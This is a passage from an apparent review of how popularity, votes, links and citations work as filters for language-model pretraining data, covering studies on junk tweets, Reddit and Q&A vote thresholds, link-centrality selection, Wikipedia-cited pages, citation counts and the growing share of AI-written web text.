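Compared with the model trained on random tweets, the model trained on popular tweets scored 12.7 points lower on ARC-Challenge, and the model trained on tweets with no reactions scored 3.9 points higher. Most of the gap between the latter two models therefore seems to come from something harmful in very popular tweets rather than from any special merit in ignored ones.

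The effect of popularity still cannot be separated from the effects of topic and tone, because the short, popular tweets in the junk set were angrier, more negative and more often about the writer than the control tweets. Xing and colleagues treat these differences as possible causes and note that they could not isolate particular kinds of content. They did rule out repetition as a cause, since the control set contained more duplicates.

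Much of the loss came from the model skipping its reasoning. When the Llama model answered ARC-Challenge questions directly, training on short, popular tweets left it 4.6 points behind the control. When it was told to think step by step, the gap was 14.9 points. After training on short, popular tweets, the model gave no reasoning at all in about 75 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 30 percent after training on tweets chosen only for being short. Training on a million tokens of one-line remarks may have taught the model to give similarly short answers.

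The damage went beyond format, however. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers did not help, although criticism from a stronger model did. Even after ten times as much instruction tuning, the model scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge.

#### Safety and personality

The safety scores have to be compared with those for the neutral sets, because almost any further training weakened the model's refusals. Ordinary web text raised the AdvBench risk from 61.4 to 75.2. The 6.4 points for popularity alone are small compared with that 13.8-point increase.

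Xing and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test based on everyday situations. The Llama model's score for psychopathy was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after the control tweets and 75.7 after the junk. Its score for narcissism was 21.9 after the control tweets and 47.0 after the junk.

The personality results are a weak basis for choosing a corpus. The large differences barely appear in the other models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the psychopathy score was 1.1 after training on junk and 0.3 after training on the control, and narcissism was slightly lower after junk. The Llama scores also did not rise steadily with the share of junk, since a half-and-half mixture produced a lower psychopathy score than the control tweets alone.

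#### From tweets to pretraining

Reasoning declined more consistently, but the size of the decline also depended on the model. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the gap between junk and control was 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B and between 3.9 and 6.7 points for the three Qwen models. The separate popularity test used only Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four. A 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 5 points on direct ARC-Challenge questions after training on junk, but the comparison was with the original model instead of one trained on control tweets.

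These models had also finished their training, so new text could overwrite skills they already had. The extent of the overwriting depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. With a rate ten times lower, the gap on RULER shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points. A model pretrained from scratch has no finished skills to lose, and its training data mixes each tweet with millions of other documents. The code models in the BigCode experiment trained on over 30,000 times as many tokens as these models trained on in tweets, counting all three passes.

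The effect also depends on the share of popular tweets in the mixture. When short, popular tweets made up 20 percent and control tweets the rest, the Llama model scored 71.2 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 72.1 for control tweets alone, and the two mixtures gave the same score on RULER. Tweets with over 500 reactions supply about 3 percent of the text in a natural sample of Twitter, and a much smaller share of the web. Removing them from a general corpus would therefore probably change little, but the experiment is a reason not to weight them heavily.

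Xing and colleagues suggest screening text by engagement as a safeguard, which would remove some of what a vote filter keeps. But their threshold of 500 reactions is very different from WebText's 3 karma, and their experiment compared extremes without testing a low threshold. They also note that Reddit threads often contain longer explanations and arguments, and they don't claim that their findings apply there.

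### Vote thresholds on Reddit and question-and-answer sites

The best-documented vote threshold for text written on Reddit itself comes from *Dolma*, a corpus of three trillion tokens. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to 2023 and dropped comments that scored below 3 or had fewer than 500 characters. They also dropped everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. Reddit text makes up just under 3 percent of the finished corpus.

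The vote threshold has two stated justifications besides the precedent of WebText. Low scores are more common for comments deep inside a thread, and for content likely to start emotionally charged arguments. The first reason has little to do with readers' judgment, since a comment far down a thread gets few votes partly because few people see it. Such a comment may still be poor training text, because it answers a remark that is missing once the corpus treats each comment as a separate document. If that is why the threshold helps, a rule based on depth in the thread would work as well without discarding good comments that arrived late.

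The main paper has no separate ablation of the vote threshold. Soldaini and colleagues tested how to present Reddit threads by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, and found that separate comments worked better than whole conversations joined into one document. They could have tested the vote threshold the same way. Good results from models trained on the full corpus don't show whether the threshold helped, because it affected only a small part of the text.

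The length rule makes the threshold safer than the tweet experiment might suggest. At about four characters per token, 500 characters are about 125 tokens, so nearly every comment that survived would have counted as long in that experiment, and few short, popular comments remain. It is unknown whether popularity also does harm among long comments, because no one trained on long, popular tweets as a separate group.

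Soldaini and colleagues also filtered Dolma's code by stars, and their results seem to contradict BigCode's. They compared a basic set of rules with the same set plus several rules they credit to the StarCoder pipeline. The added rules removed projects with few or no stars, files with too few or too many comments, and web pages with little code. The larger set of rules gave better results. But the added rules were tested together, and the comment rule may explain the improvement, since a similar rule raised HumanEval scores by up to 2 points in the BigCode experiment while the star filter lowered them.

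The order of posting strongly affects votes on question-and-answer sites, even though these sites seem better suited to using votes because readers can compare several answers to the same question. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports on 411,604 pairs of answers to mathematics questions on Math Stack Exchange. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3 percent of pairs, while the longer answer did in only 52.9 percent.

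A stricter score threshold would favor early answers even more strongly. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least 5, the earlier answer scored higher 76.4 percent of the time. Some of this may reflect quality, since people who know a subject well can answer quickly, but being posted first probably helps too.

The dataset built from these answers labels an answer as good if the asker had accepted it and its score was at least 3, and as bad if its score was 0 or lower. It leaves out everything in between. Words such as "added" and "edit" predicted the good label, because authors often edit an answer after it has received votes. A content classifier trained on these labels could learn to favour such words even though they had nothing to do with why readers voted for the answer. Removing edit notes, or using each answer's first version, would prevent this.

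The effect of votes in WebText and in the *DataComp-LM* classifier also remains unknown. A direct test would not need much computing power. Each of BigCode's test runs, for comparison, took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors that were already old in 2023. A builder could pair long answers to the same question that were posted within a few hours of each other, then train one model on the higher-scoring answer from each pair, one on the lower-scoring answer and one on a random choice. The three training sets would then be nearly equal in size and in the subject, length and age of their answers. If the model trained on the higher-scoring answers performed best, builders could then test whether votes still help after a content classifier has filtered the data.

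## Testing filters built on links and citations

Researchers have tested links as a selection signal more directly than votes, and most of the results are negative. In three studies, favouring the best-linked pages or hosts did no better than choosing at random. One of those studies got better models by mixing well-linked hosts with obscure ones, but only at the larger of two model sizes, and a content classifier helped more. Hardly anyone has tested citations, and the closest experiment found no benefit.

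### How centrality scores work

Centrality scores treat the web as a graph in which each host or page is a point and each link is an arrow. PageRank gives a host a high score if other high-scoring hosts link to it:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

Here *N* is the number of hosts, *L*(*u*) is the number of hosts that *u* links to, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The score is the share of time an imaginary surfer would spend on the host if they followed a random link with probability *d* and otherwise jumped to a random host.

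Harmonic centrality measures how close other hosts are:

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{\ell(u,v)}$$

where ℓ(*u*,*v*) is the number of links on the shortest route from *u* to *v*. A host that links directly to *v* adds 1, a host two links away adds ½, and a host with no route to *v* adds nothing.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a host lies on the shortest routes between other hosts:

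$$B(v) = \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{r_v(x,y)}{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every pair of other hosts *x* and *y* with a route from *x* to *y*. Here *r*(*x*,*y*) is the number of shortest routes from *x* to *y*, and *r*<sub>*v*</sub>(*x*,*y*) is the number of those that pass through *v*.

Katz centrality adds up all the routes that lead to a host:

$$K(v) = \tau + \eta \sum_{u \to v} K(u)$$

Every host starts with a score of τ and receives a fraction η of the score of each host that links to it. A route of *k* links therefore contributes η<sup>*k*</sup>τ, so distant hosts count for less. The fraction η must be small enough to keep the total finite.

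These scores can disagree even on a tiny graph. Suppose hosts A, B and C each link only to D, and D links only to E. With *d* = 0.85, η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the scores are:

| Host | Linking hosts | PageRank | Harmonic | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 0.34 | 3 | 3 | 1.30 |
| E | 1 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.13 |

PageRank ranks E first because D links only to E and passes its whole score to it. The other measures rank D first, and E has a betweenness of zero because no route passes through it. A bad result for one kind of centrality therefore doesn't rule out the others. None of the formulas uses data on people following the links.

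### Selecting pages by PageRank

The earliest of these tests comes from the *DataComp-LM* project. In 2024 Li, Fang and colleagues sorted the documents in their cleaned web pool into five groups of equal size by the PageRank of each document's host. They trained a model of about a billion parameters on each group. From the highest PageRank group to the lowest, the models scored 26.1, 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1. A model trained on a sample from all five groups scored 27.8.

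The scores don't rise or fall steadily with PageRank, and the best-linked group scored lowest. If PageRank had nothing to do with content, each group would amount to a random sample and score about the same as the mixture. All five groups scored lower, by 1.1 points on average, which suggests that PageRank separates different kinds of pages and that the model learned more from training on all of them.

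Chance may account for part of the gap, because the same pool scored 27.5 in another comparison by the same team. No group beat even that lower score.

### Crawling by inbound links

Links might be more useful at an earlier stage, when a crawler has to choose among pages it hasn't read. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated this choice on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. The crawlers started from 10,000 random pages, and each followed links until it had collected 20 million. One prioritized the pages with the most inbound links, one chose at random, and one prioritized the pages that the *DataComp-LM* classifier scored highest.

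The team trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection and compared it with a model trained on pages from the top tenth of the whole index, as ranked by the classifier. The table shows the score of each crawler's model as a share of that model's score. In the last column, the crawler collected 40 million pages and the classifier kept the half it ranked higher.

| Crawler's priority | 20 million pages, all used | 40 million pages, better half used |
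|---|---|---|
| Most inbound links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| Highest classifier score | 95.3% | not tested |

Crawling by inbound links did worse than crawling at random, with the largest gap on tests of world knowledge. Yu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the inbound-link crawler would need to collect 96 million pages to match the classifier-guided one.

The guided crawler kept only 21 percent as many pages as the inbound-link crawler would need, but that figure overstates its advantage because it has to fetch a page before it can score it. It fetched 48 percent as many pages in total.

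Links still helped the guided crawler find good pages, because pages with high classifier scores tended to link to other high-scoring pages. The quality of the pages linking to a page was informative, but their number was not. This resembles PageRank, except that the initial judgment of quality comes from the text.

This test may make links look less useful than they would on the open web. The search engine probably used links to choose which pages to index, so the least-linked pages were already missing. The test also counted links page by page, which favours home pages, contact forms and terms of service because site templates link to them throughout a site.

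### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

In June 2026, Badoni, Chen and Wang tested whether models learn different things from central and peripheral hosts, rather than assuming that central hosts are better. They ranked the documents in a cleaned pool of about 200 billion tokens by the centrality of their hosts, then trained models on documents from the top of the ranking, the bottom, or both.

The smaller models had 412 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The larger ones had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion. The scores are average accuracies on 23 tasks and can't be compared directly with those from *DataComp-LM*, because that paper sets random guessing at zero.

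| Documents selected | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Highest PageRank-like score | not reported | 39.6 |
| Most central hosts (betweenness) | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| Least central hosts (betweenness) | 31.6 | 40.0 |
| Half most central, half least central | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| Highest content-classifier score | 34.5 | 42.3 |
| Half and half, combined with the classifier | not reported | 43.8 |

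The PageRank-like score is eigenvector centrality, which takes less computation than PageRank. It did not beat random selection, and neither did PageRank in the *DataComp-LM* test.

In the larger model, an even mixture of documents from central and peripheral hosts beat random selection by 1.6 points and also beat either kind alone. Mixtures with a quarter or three quarters of central documents scored 40.5 and 41.0. This pattern supports the view that central and peripheral hosts complement each other.

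The smaller model did not show the same benefit. The best of the six mixtures tested at that size gained only 0.1 points; it was one quarter central and three quarters peripheral by Katz centrality. The half-and-half betweenness mixture that did best at the larger size scored one point below random selection.

Badoni and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use the extra variety and that the gain may keep growing with model size. That is possible, but results from two sizes can't establish a trend, especially without repeated runs. More than half of the larger model's gain came from three of the 23 tasks: common-sense questions, completing brackets, and logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam.

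The ranking of datasets can also change with scale, as Mohri and colleagues found for filtered and unfiltered text. A result from a 1.4-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about what would help a model hundreds of times larger.

#### Obscure hosts and factual knowledge

Peripheral hosts helped most clearly on the tests that Badoni and colleagues group as science and factual knowledge. On these tests, the larger model averaged 34.2 after training on random documents, 35.4 with the hosts lowest in betweenness, and 35.3 with those lowest in Katz centrality. It averaged 33.9 with the hosts highest in betweenness. The team attributes this pattern to small sites holding specialised facts that large ones leave out.

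The six tests include the law-school logic puzzles, which have little to do with factual knowledge but accounted for almost half of the betweenness gain. The Katz result is more convincing because scores rose on all five other tests. In the smaller model, however, both peripheral selections scored slightly below random selection on the same six tests, at 26.4 and 26.2 compared with 26.8.

The content classifier reached 38.9 on these tests, a much larger improvement than either peripheral selection produced. The evidence for keeping obscure hosts is therefore modest, but it counts against a filter that requires links or votes. If small sites supply facts that models can't get elsewhere, such a filter would remove some of the most useful text.

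The hosts at the top of the betweenness ranking also show that centrality has little to do with what people choose to read. Facebook, Google, YouTube and Instagram come first, and websites commonly link to such platforms with standard buttons. The eighth host, gmpg.org, holds a small technical specification that many website templates refer to automatically. Little-known article sites such as toptohigh.com and kingranks.com rank above English Wikipedia, possibly because of link farms, which are groups of sites built to link to one another.

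### How much centrality adds to a classifier

The study's best result, 43.8, came from combining betweenness with the *DataComp-LM* classifier. All 18 combinations reported beat the classifier alone. Badoni and colleagues conclude from this that centrality captures information the classifier lacks, but their formula gives reason to doubt that conclusion.

They convert each score *s* to exp(*s* − *s*<sub>max</sub>), which lies between 0 and 1, and then multiply the two results. With *c* for a host's betweenness and *q* for a document's classifier score, the product is

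$$e^{\,c - c_{\max}} \cdot e^{\,q - q_{\max}} = e^{\,(c + q) - (c_{\max} + q_{\max})}$$

The maximum values are the same for every document, so ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the plain sum *c* + *q*. The calculation that follows is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's formula and published scores. The classifier's score is a probability and can range from 0 to 1, while betweenness ranges only from 0 to 0.198:

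| Host | Betweenness | Centrality factor | Equivalent rise in classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| facebook.com | 0.198 | 1.000 | 0.198 |
| youtube.com | 0.107 | 0.913 | 0.107 |
| en.wikipedia.org | 0.025 | 0.841 | 0.025 |
| A host near the upper end of the main range | 0.00001 | 0.820 | 0.00001 |
| A host with no betweenness | 0 | 0.820 | 0 |

English Wikipedia has the tenth-highest betweenness in the graph, so every host ranked below it gets a bonus of less than 0.025. Most hosts have a betweenness of 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>. For their pages, centrality can only break near-ties in classifier scores.

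In effect, the formula favours a short list of websites more than it measures centrality. For the few giant hosts, the bonus can decide a page's rank, because this classifier gives most English pages very low scores. In Ostendorff's sample, nine tenths of English hosts had a median score of 0.065 or less. A Facebook page with a classifier score of zero would outrank a typical page from any of those hosts, unless that host also had a large bonus.

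The team ranked pages differently for the peripheral half of the mixture, dividing the centrality factor by the quality factor and selecting the lowest values, which is the same as selecting the highest values of *q* − *c*. This ranking penalises the giant hosts and otherwise orders pages almost exactly as the classifier does, so the two halves should contain many of the same documents. Unless the team removed the overlap, which they don't mention doing, the model trained twice on many of the pages the classifier scored highest, and that stricter selection might have helped by itself.

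Something other than centrality seems to have produced most of the gain. The ranking that favours central hosts scored 42.8 on its own and the one that penalises them scored 43.6, while the classifier alone scored 42.3. If centrality were useful in one direction, opposite adjustments would probably not both help. Excluding the giant hosts may have helped, since the ranking that penalises them did better.

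Another likely cause of the 1.5-point gain is that the baseline scored low by chance. About two thirds of the gain comes from two tasks, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. The baseline, the larger model trained on the classifier's selection, scored 21.9 and 50.8 on them, close to the 20 and 50 percent expected from guessing. The smaller model trained the same way scored 36.0 and 56.0. A model more than three times as large should not be worse at both tasks, so the baseline's scores on them are probably noise. All 18 combinations were compared with this baseline, so its low scores make every one of them look better. Without the two tasks, the best combination's gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.6.

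This problem doesn't affect the mixture that used centrality alone, because that mixture depended only on the order of the hosts. A fairer test of the combination would take the logarithm of betweenness, whose values then roughly follow a bell curve, and standardise both scores. It would also repeat the baseline several times. Without such a test, the 43.8 is weak evidence that links add anything to a good content classifier.

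### Centrality and language in Common Crawl

All the selection tests on Common Crawl data are limited because Common Crawl had already used harmonic centrality to choose what to fetch. In October 2026 Ostendorff examined that choice by simulating different crawling orders on pages Common Crawl had already collected. Ostendorff counted a page as good if a content classifier gave it a high score.

With a budget of 10 percent of the pages, visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. Visiting them with perfect knowledge of each host's share of good pages would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) in the collection from 422 to 223.

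A host's harmonic centrality correlated weakly with its median classifier score, from −0.083 to +0.207 across 12 classifiers. The *DataComp-LM* classifier had the lowest correlation overall, but its correlation was +0.064 among English hosts and +0.017 among hosts in other languages.

This can happen when language affects both measurements. Suppose two English hosts have centralities of 8 and 10 and quality scores of 0.1 and 0.2, while two Spanish hosts have centralities of 2 and 4 and scores of 0.7 and 0.8. Within each language, the more central host scores higher. Across all four hosts, centrality and quality score are negatively correlated, because the English hosts are more central and the classifier scores them lower.

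The *DataComp-LM* classifier strongly favors non-English hosts, although its training examples were English. Its median score was 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English ones. One of Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers favors English hosts, which makes centrality look more useful than it is when all languages are combined. The correlation between centrality and that classifier's scores was +0.167 across all hosts, but +0.127 within English and only +0.012 within the other languages.

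Differences in language can't explain all the earlier failures. Yu and colleagues simulated their crawls entirely on English pages, and inbound links still did worse than chance. Even within English, most of the correlations in Ostendorff's data are small, and the highest is +0.237, with FineWeb-Edu's scores for educational value. Under the simple normal model used earlier for thresholds, keeping the most central tenth of English hosts would raise the average FineWeb-Edu score by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the average *DataComp-LM* score by only 0.1.

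These correlations are useful before a crawler fetches a page, because it can't yet run a classifier on the text and even a weak hint of the score helps. Once a builder has the text, they can compute the score directly. Centrality would then help only if it predicted something the classifier misses, and Ostendorff trained no language models to test this.

Even for deciding what to crawl, scoring a small sample of a host's text works better than measuring how central the host is in the link graph. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetched three pages from each host, scored them, and then crawled the best hosts fully. At small crawl budgets, it found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all hosts equally. Crawling central hosts more deeply made almost no difference.

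Common Crawl's actual coverage indicates how much text a better rule might add. Across 5.65 million hosts, the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to the host's quality, with a correlation of −0.08. Ostendorff estimates that one crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched, or about 58 billion tokens if a page averages 1,000 tokens. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. Half of the missing pages were on hosts where Common Crawl had fetched less than a fifth of the known pages.

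### Pages that Wikipedia cites

Wikipedia citations are one of the better signs of reading, and their best-known use is in Meta's first Llama model. *LLaMA* (2023) took 67 percent of its training text from Common Crawl. To filter these pages, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded every page the classifier didn't label as a reference.

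This uses the same approach as GPT-3's filter, with Wikipedia's editors in place of Reddit's voters. It has the same weakness, because it measures how closely a page resembles cited pages instead of whether the page was cited.

*RedPajama* (2024) is an open reconstruction of the Llama corpus. Its team had to guess many details that the original paper left out. They extracted 38 million web addresses from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier on their individual words. They then dropped every Common Crawl document that scored below 0.25, which left about as much web text as Llama had used.

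No controlled test shows whether this filter helped. Li, Fang and colleagues compared several existing corpora using models of about a billion parameters. RedPajama's web portion scored 24.0, while RefinedWeb, which uses rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 25.1. However, the two corpora were also built with different tools for extracting text from web pages, and the choice of tool alone can change scores by more than 3 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the citations.

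Nobody seems to have tested training directly on the pages that Wikipedia cites either, although the experiment looks feasible. At 1,000 tokens per page, the 38 million cited addresses would supply up to 38 billion tokens, more than Badoni and colleagues used for each of their larger models. Dead links and repeated addresses would reduce that number, but older crawls hold copies of many lost pages. A fair comparison would need a second model trained on uncited pages of similar length from the same hosts. That would separate the effect of the editors' choice of page from the general quality of the sites they trust.

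### Citation counts for scientific papers

Citation counts seem well suited to selecting scientific papers, since databases record them for millions of works. *Galactica* (2022) describes a language model for science whose corpus of 48 million papers and abstracts excluded papers from journals with a low impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). This was one of several quality filters, so its effect can't be isolated from the model's results.

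The closest direct test also scored journals instead of individual papers. Laï-king and Paroubek (2024), in *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*, continued pretraining BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on abstracts from the medical database PubMed. They ranked journals by h-index and by SCImago Journal Rank (SJR). A journal's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its articles have at least *h* citations each. SJR gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals, much as PageRank does for links.

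Every run processed the same number of tokens, equal to one pass over the full collection of 15.9 billion. A model trained on half of the abstracts therefore read them about twice, and one trained on a quarter read them about four times. The experiment also included random subsets of the same sizes, which the tests of GitHub stars lacked. The scores are averages over 11 biomedical tests, grouped by type of task:

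| Abstracts used for further training | A quarter of the collection | Half of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Journals with the highest h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Journals with the middle h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Journals with the highest SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |

Further training on medical text improved on the original BERT's score of 75.89, but the choice of journal made almost no difference. The largest gain over a random subset of the same size was 0.09 points, and the quarter from the journals with the highest h-index came last.

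One reason may be that PubMed abstracts are already similar in quality, with correct grammar, formal language and a standard structure. A journal's average also hides large differences between its papers. Laï-king and Paroubek suggest trying full articles, where the choice of document might matter more. Most of the tasks involved finding names, relations and topics in medical text, so the test provides little evidence about whether citations could help a large model learn which scientific claims to trust.

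One related result concerns citations to individual papers. In *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025) trained classifiers to separate scientific articles from disinformation and other health texts. Restricting the scientific examples to the most-cited tenth made no significant difference. However, the classifiers only had to recognise a type of text, which is much easier than learning from it.

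No published experiment appears to have compared a language model pretrained on papers selected by their own citation counts with one pretrained on randomly selected papers. It is therefore unknown how useful citation counts are as a filter for pretraining data.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes 720,341 pairs of papers matched by subfield and approximate date. The more-cited paper in each pair leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 percent of its own total. A paper with 10 citations can be paired with one that has 2, but a paper with 100 can't be paired with one that has 75. The team used the pairs to teach a model which research people prefer. To test a citation filter, a corpus builder could instead train one model on the more-cited papers and another on the less-cited ones, since the two sets are already nearly equal in field and age.

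Even if the more-cited papers proved better, giving them extra weight might add less than expected, because existing corpora already favour them indirectly. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports a search of two large open training corpora for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. Papers with up to four citations hardly appeared, while those with more than 128 appeared much more often. These counts include every mention of a paper, even in other papers' reference lists, so they don't show how often the full text occurs. But such a corpus already contains many descriptions of the famous papers, while the contents of an uncited paper may appear only in the paper itself.

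## Using human readership to screen out text made by or for machines

Votes and links have mostly failed to identify better training text, but they might still show that a page has human readers. That evidence becomes more useful to corpus builders as AI systems write more of the web. Estimates from 2026 of the AI-written share range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things.

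### How much of the web AI writes

In the largest measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

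These estimates depend on a large correction for detector errors. On pages from before 2022, when hardly anything online was AI-written, their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. In benchmark tests it caught about 73 percent of fully AI-written English texts but only 36 percent of those in other languages. In its simplest form, the correction is

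$$\text{true share} = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

where *m* is the share of pages the detector flags, *f* the share of human pages it flags wrongly, and *s* the share of AI pages it catches. If it flags 20 percent of English pages, the true share is about 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates vary by type of page. They also used a second detector, but it did hardly better than chance on the crawled pages, so the result rests mainly on Open Pangram.

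*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same detector and flagged only 10 percent of English pages from July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for English-only pages. The detector probably didn't miss enough AI text to explain the gap, because a stronger commercial detector gave similar totals on part of the sample, according to Pew's notes on its method. Pew analysed each page's whole body text, which can include menus and footers, and apparently set no minimum length. But even if all the flagged pages were among the 58 percent of crawled pages that pass the 500-character test, the share would be only about 17 percent. The true figure for English is therefore quite uncertain.

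New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. In the Pew sample, Open Pangram flagged 35 percent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages had a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found roughly 35 percent among websites newly published by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search traffic, found that about half of new English articles were written mostly by AI, and that this share had not grown since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues report faster growth, but they also counted pages that aren't articles, such as shops and service pages.

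He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole websites from 15 pages each, which makes false alarms very rare.

| Study | What it counts | AI share | Detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Large, but corrected for |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% false alarms |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | 1.4–1.8% false alarms, up to 2% missed on average |
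| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% | 0.12% false alarms, about 2% missed for older AI models, far more for new ones |

Estimates of AI text vary widely by type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 percent for .com pages, 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Pew's figures have the same order but are much lower, from 9.4 percent for .com to 0.8 percent for .gov. Gilbert cites estimates, without error rates, of up to 40 percent for LinkedIn and around 5 percent for Reddit and Wikipedia in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Gilbert, who moderates the Reddit forum AskHistorians, credits the difference partly to volunteer moderators who remove AI text. If that is right, a post that survives on a strictly moderated forum may be better evidence of a human author than a post with many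 votes.

### Whether AI text attracts fewer readers

AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six tiers by PageRank. The top tier holds 2.7 percent of pages, and 11.6 percent of those contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier. The difference was nearly the same after they adjusted for language, text length and type of domain.

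Google also seems to show AI text less often. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* classified 14 percent of the articles in Google's results in June 2025 as AI-generated, but only 7 percent of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles. Correcting for that lowers the two figures to about 10 and 3 percent, which raises the ratio between them from two to more than three.

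A larger study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found a weaker pattern. In *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (2026), pages that were at least 80 percent AI-written made up 8.4 percent of first-place results and 11.7 percent of tenth-place results. Pages with less than half AI text appeared in search results two to three times as often as the others.

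Neither study shows that Google ranks pages lower because AI wrote them. AI pages are newer and have fewer links, and either difference could lower their rank. In He and Govindan's test with 10,000 how-to queries, Bing ranked AI-dominated sites almost as high as other sites. The typical AI-dominated site had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and 44 percent of queries had at least one AI-dominated site in the top ten.

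He and Govindan also found signs that AI-dominated sites have fewer loyal readers. These sites were less likely to use newsletter tools, and 3.1 percent had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6 percent of other sites. This evidence is indirect because it shows how site owners hoped to make money rather than who visited.

None of these studies counted readers. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic but did not measure it. Some evidence suggests that people who see AI text like it well enough. He and Govindan cite research in which users of a question-and-answer site reacted to AI answers much as they did to human ones, and the students in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred the AI-written answer in most pairs. Votes may therefore be worse than links or visits at separating AI text from human text.

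### Readers and authors

A record of readers is direct evidence that people read a page, but only weak evidence that a person wrote it. People read AI-written recipes, and most of the pages that small clubs and businesses write for themselves have no readers.

The figures for links show how weak the second kind of evidence is. Let *a* be the share of AI pages before filtering, and *L* how many times as likely a human page is to pass the filter as an AI page. The AI share afterwards is

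$$a' = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)L}$$

Keeping only the top PageRank tier corresponds to an *L* of about 2.4. Reducing the AI share from 24 to 1 percent would take an *L* of about 31. The table compares the link filter with Open Pangram, using the detector's error rates for English:

| Filter | Human pages kept | AI pages kept | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Top PageRank tier only | 3.1% | 1.3% | 12% |
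| Pages Open Pangram doesn't flag | 95.5% | 27.5% | 8% |
| Both | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4% |

The detector removes more AI text and loses far fewer human pages. The last row assumes that the two filters make independent errors. This assumption is optimistic because Open Pangram raised more false alarms in the top tier than in the middle tier.

Detectors of machine-written text can fail to recognise the writing of new models. He and Govindan built their method in mid-2025 on an open detector called Binoculars. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, the method failed to identify any of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site that He and Govindan made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages in a small test correctly, but the test cost about $100. At that price, checking the 9.7 billion documents left after the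 *Olmo 3* team removed duplicates would cost around $700 million. A readership signal doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, so it could help choose which pages to check.

But old readership records can mislead because sites change hands. About two thirds of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had existed before 2023. A third of those had been unused or inactive before their owners filled them with AI text. For example, CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A host score based on the nonprofit's links would have counted in favor of those posts.

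### Model collapse

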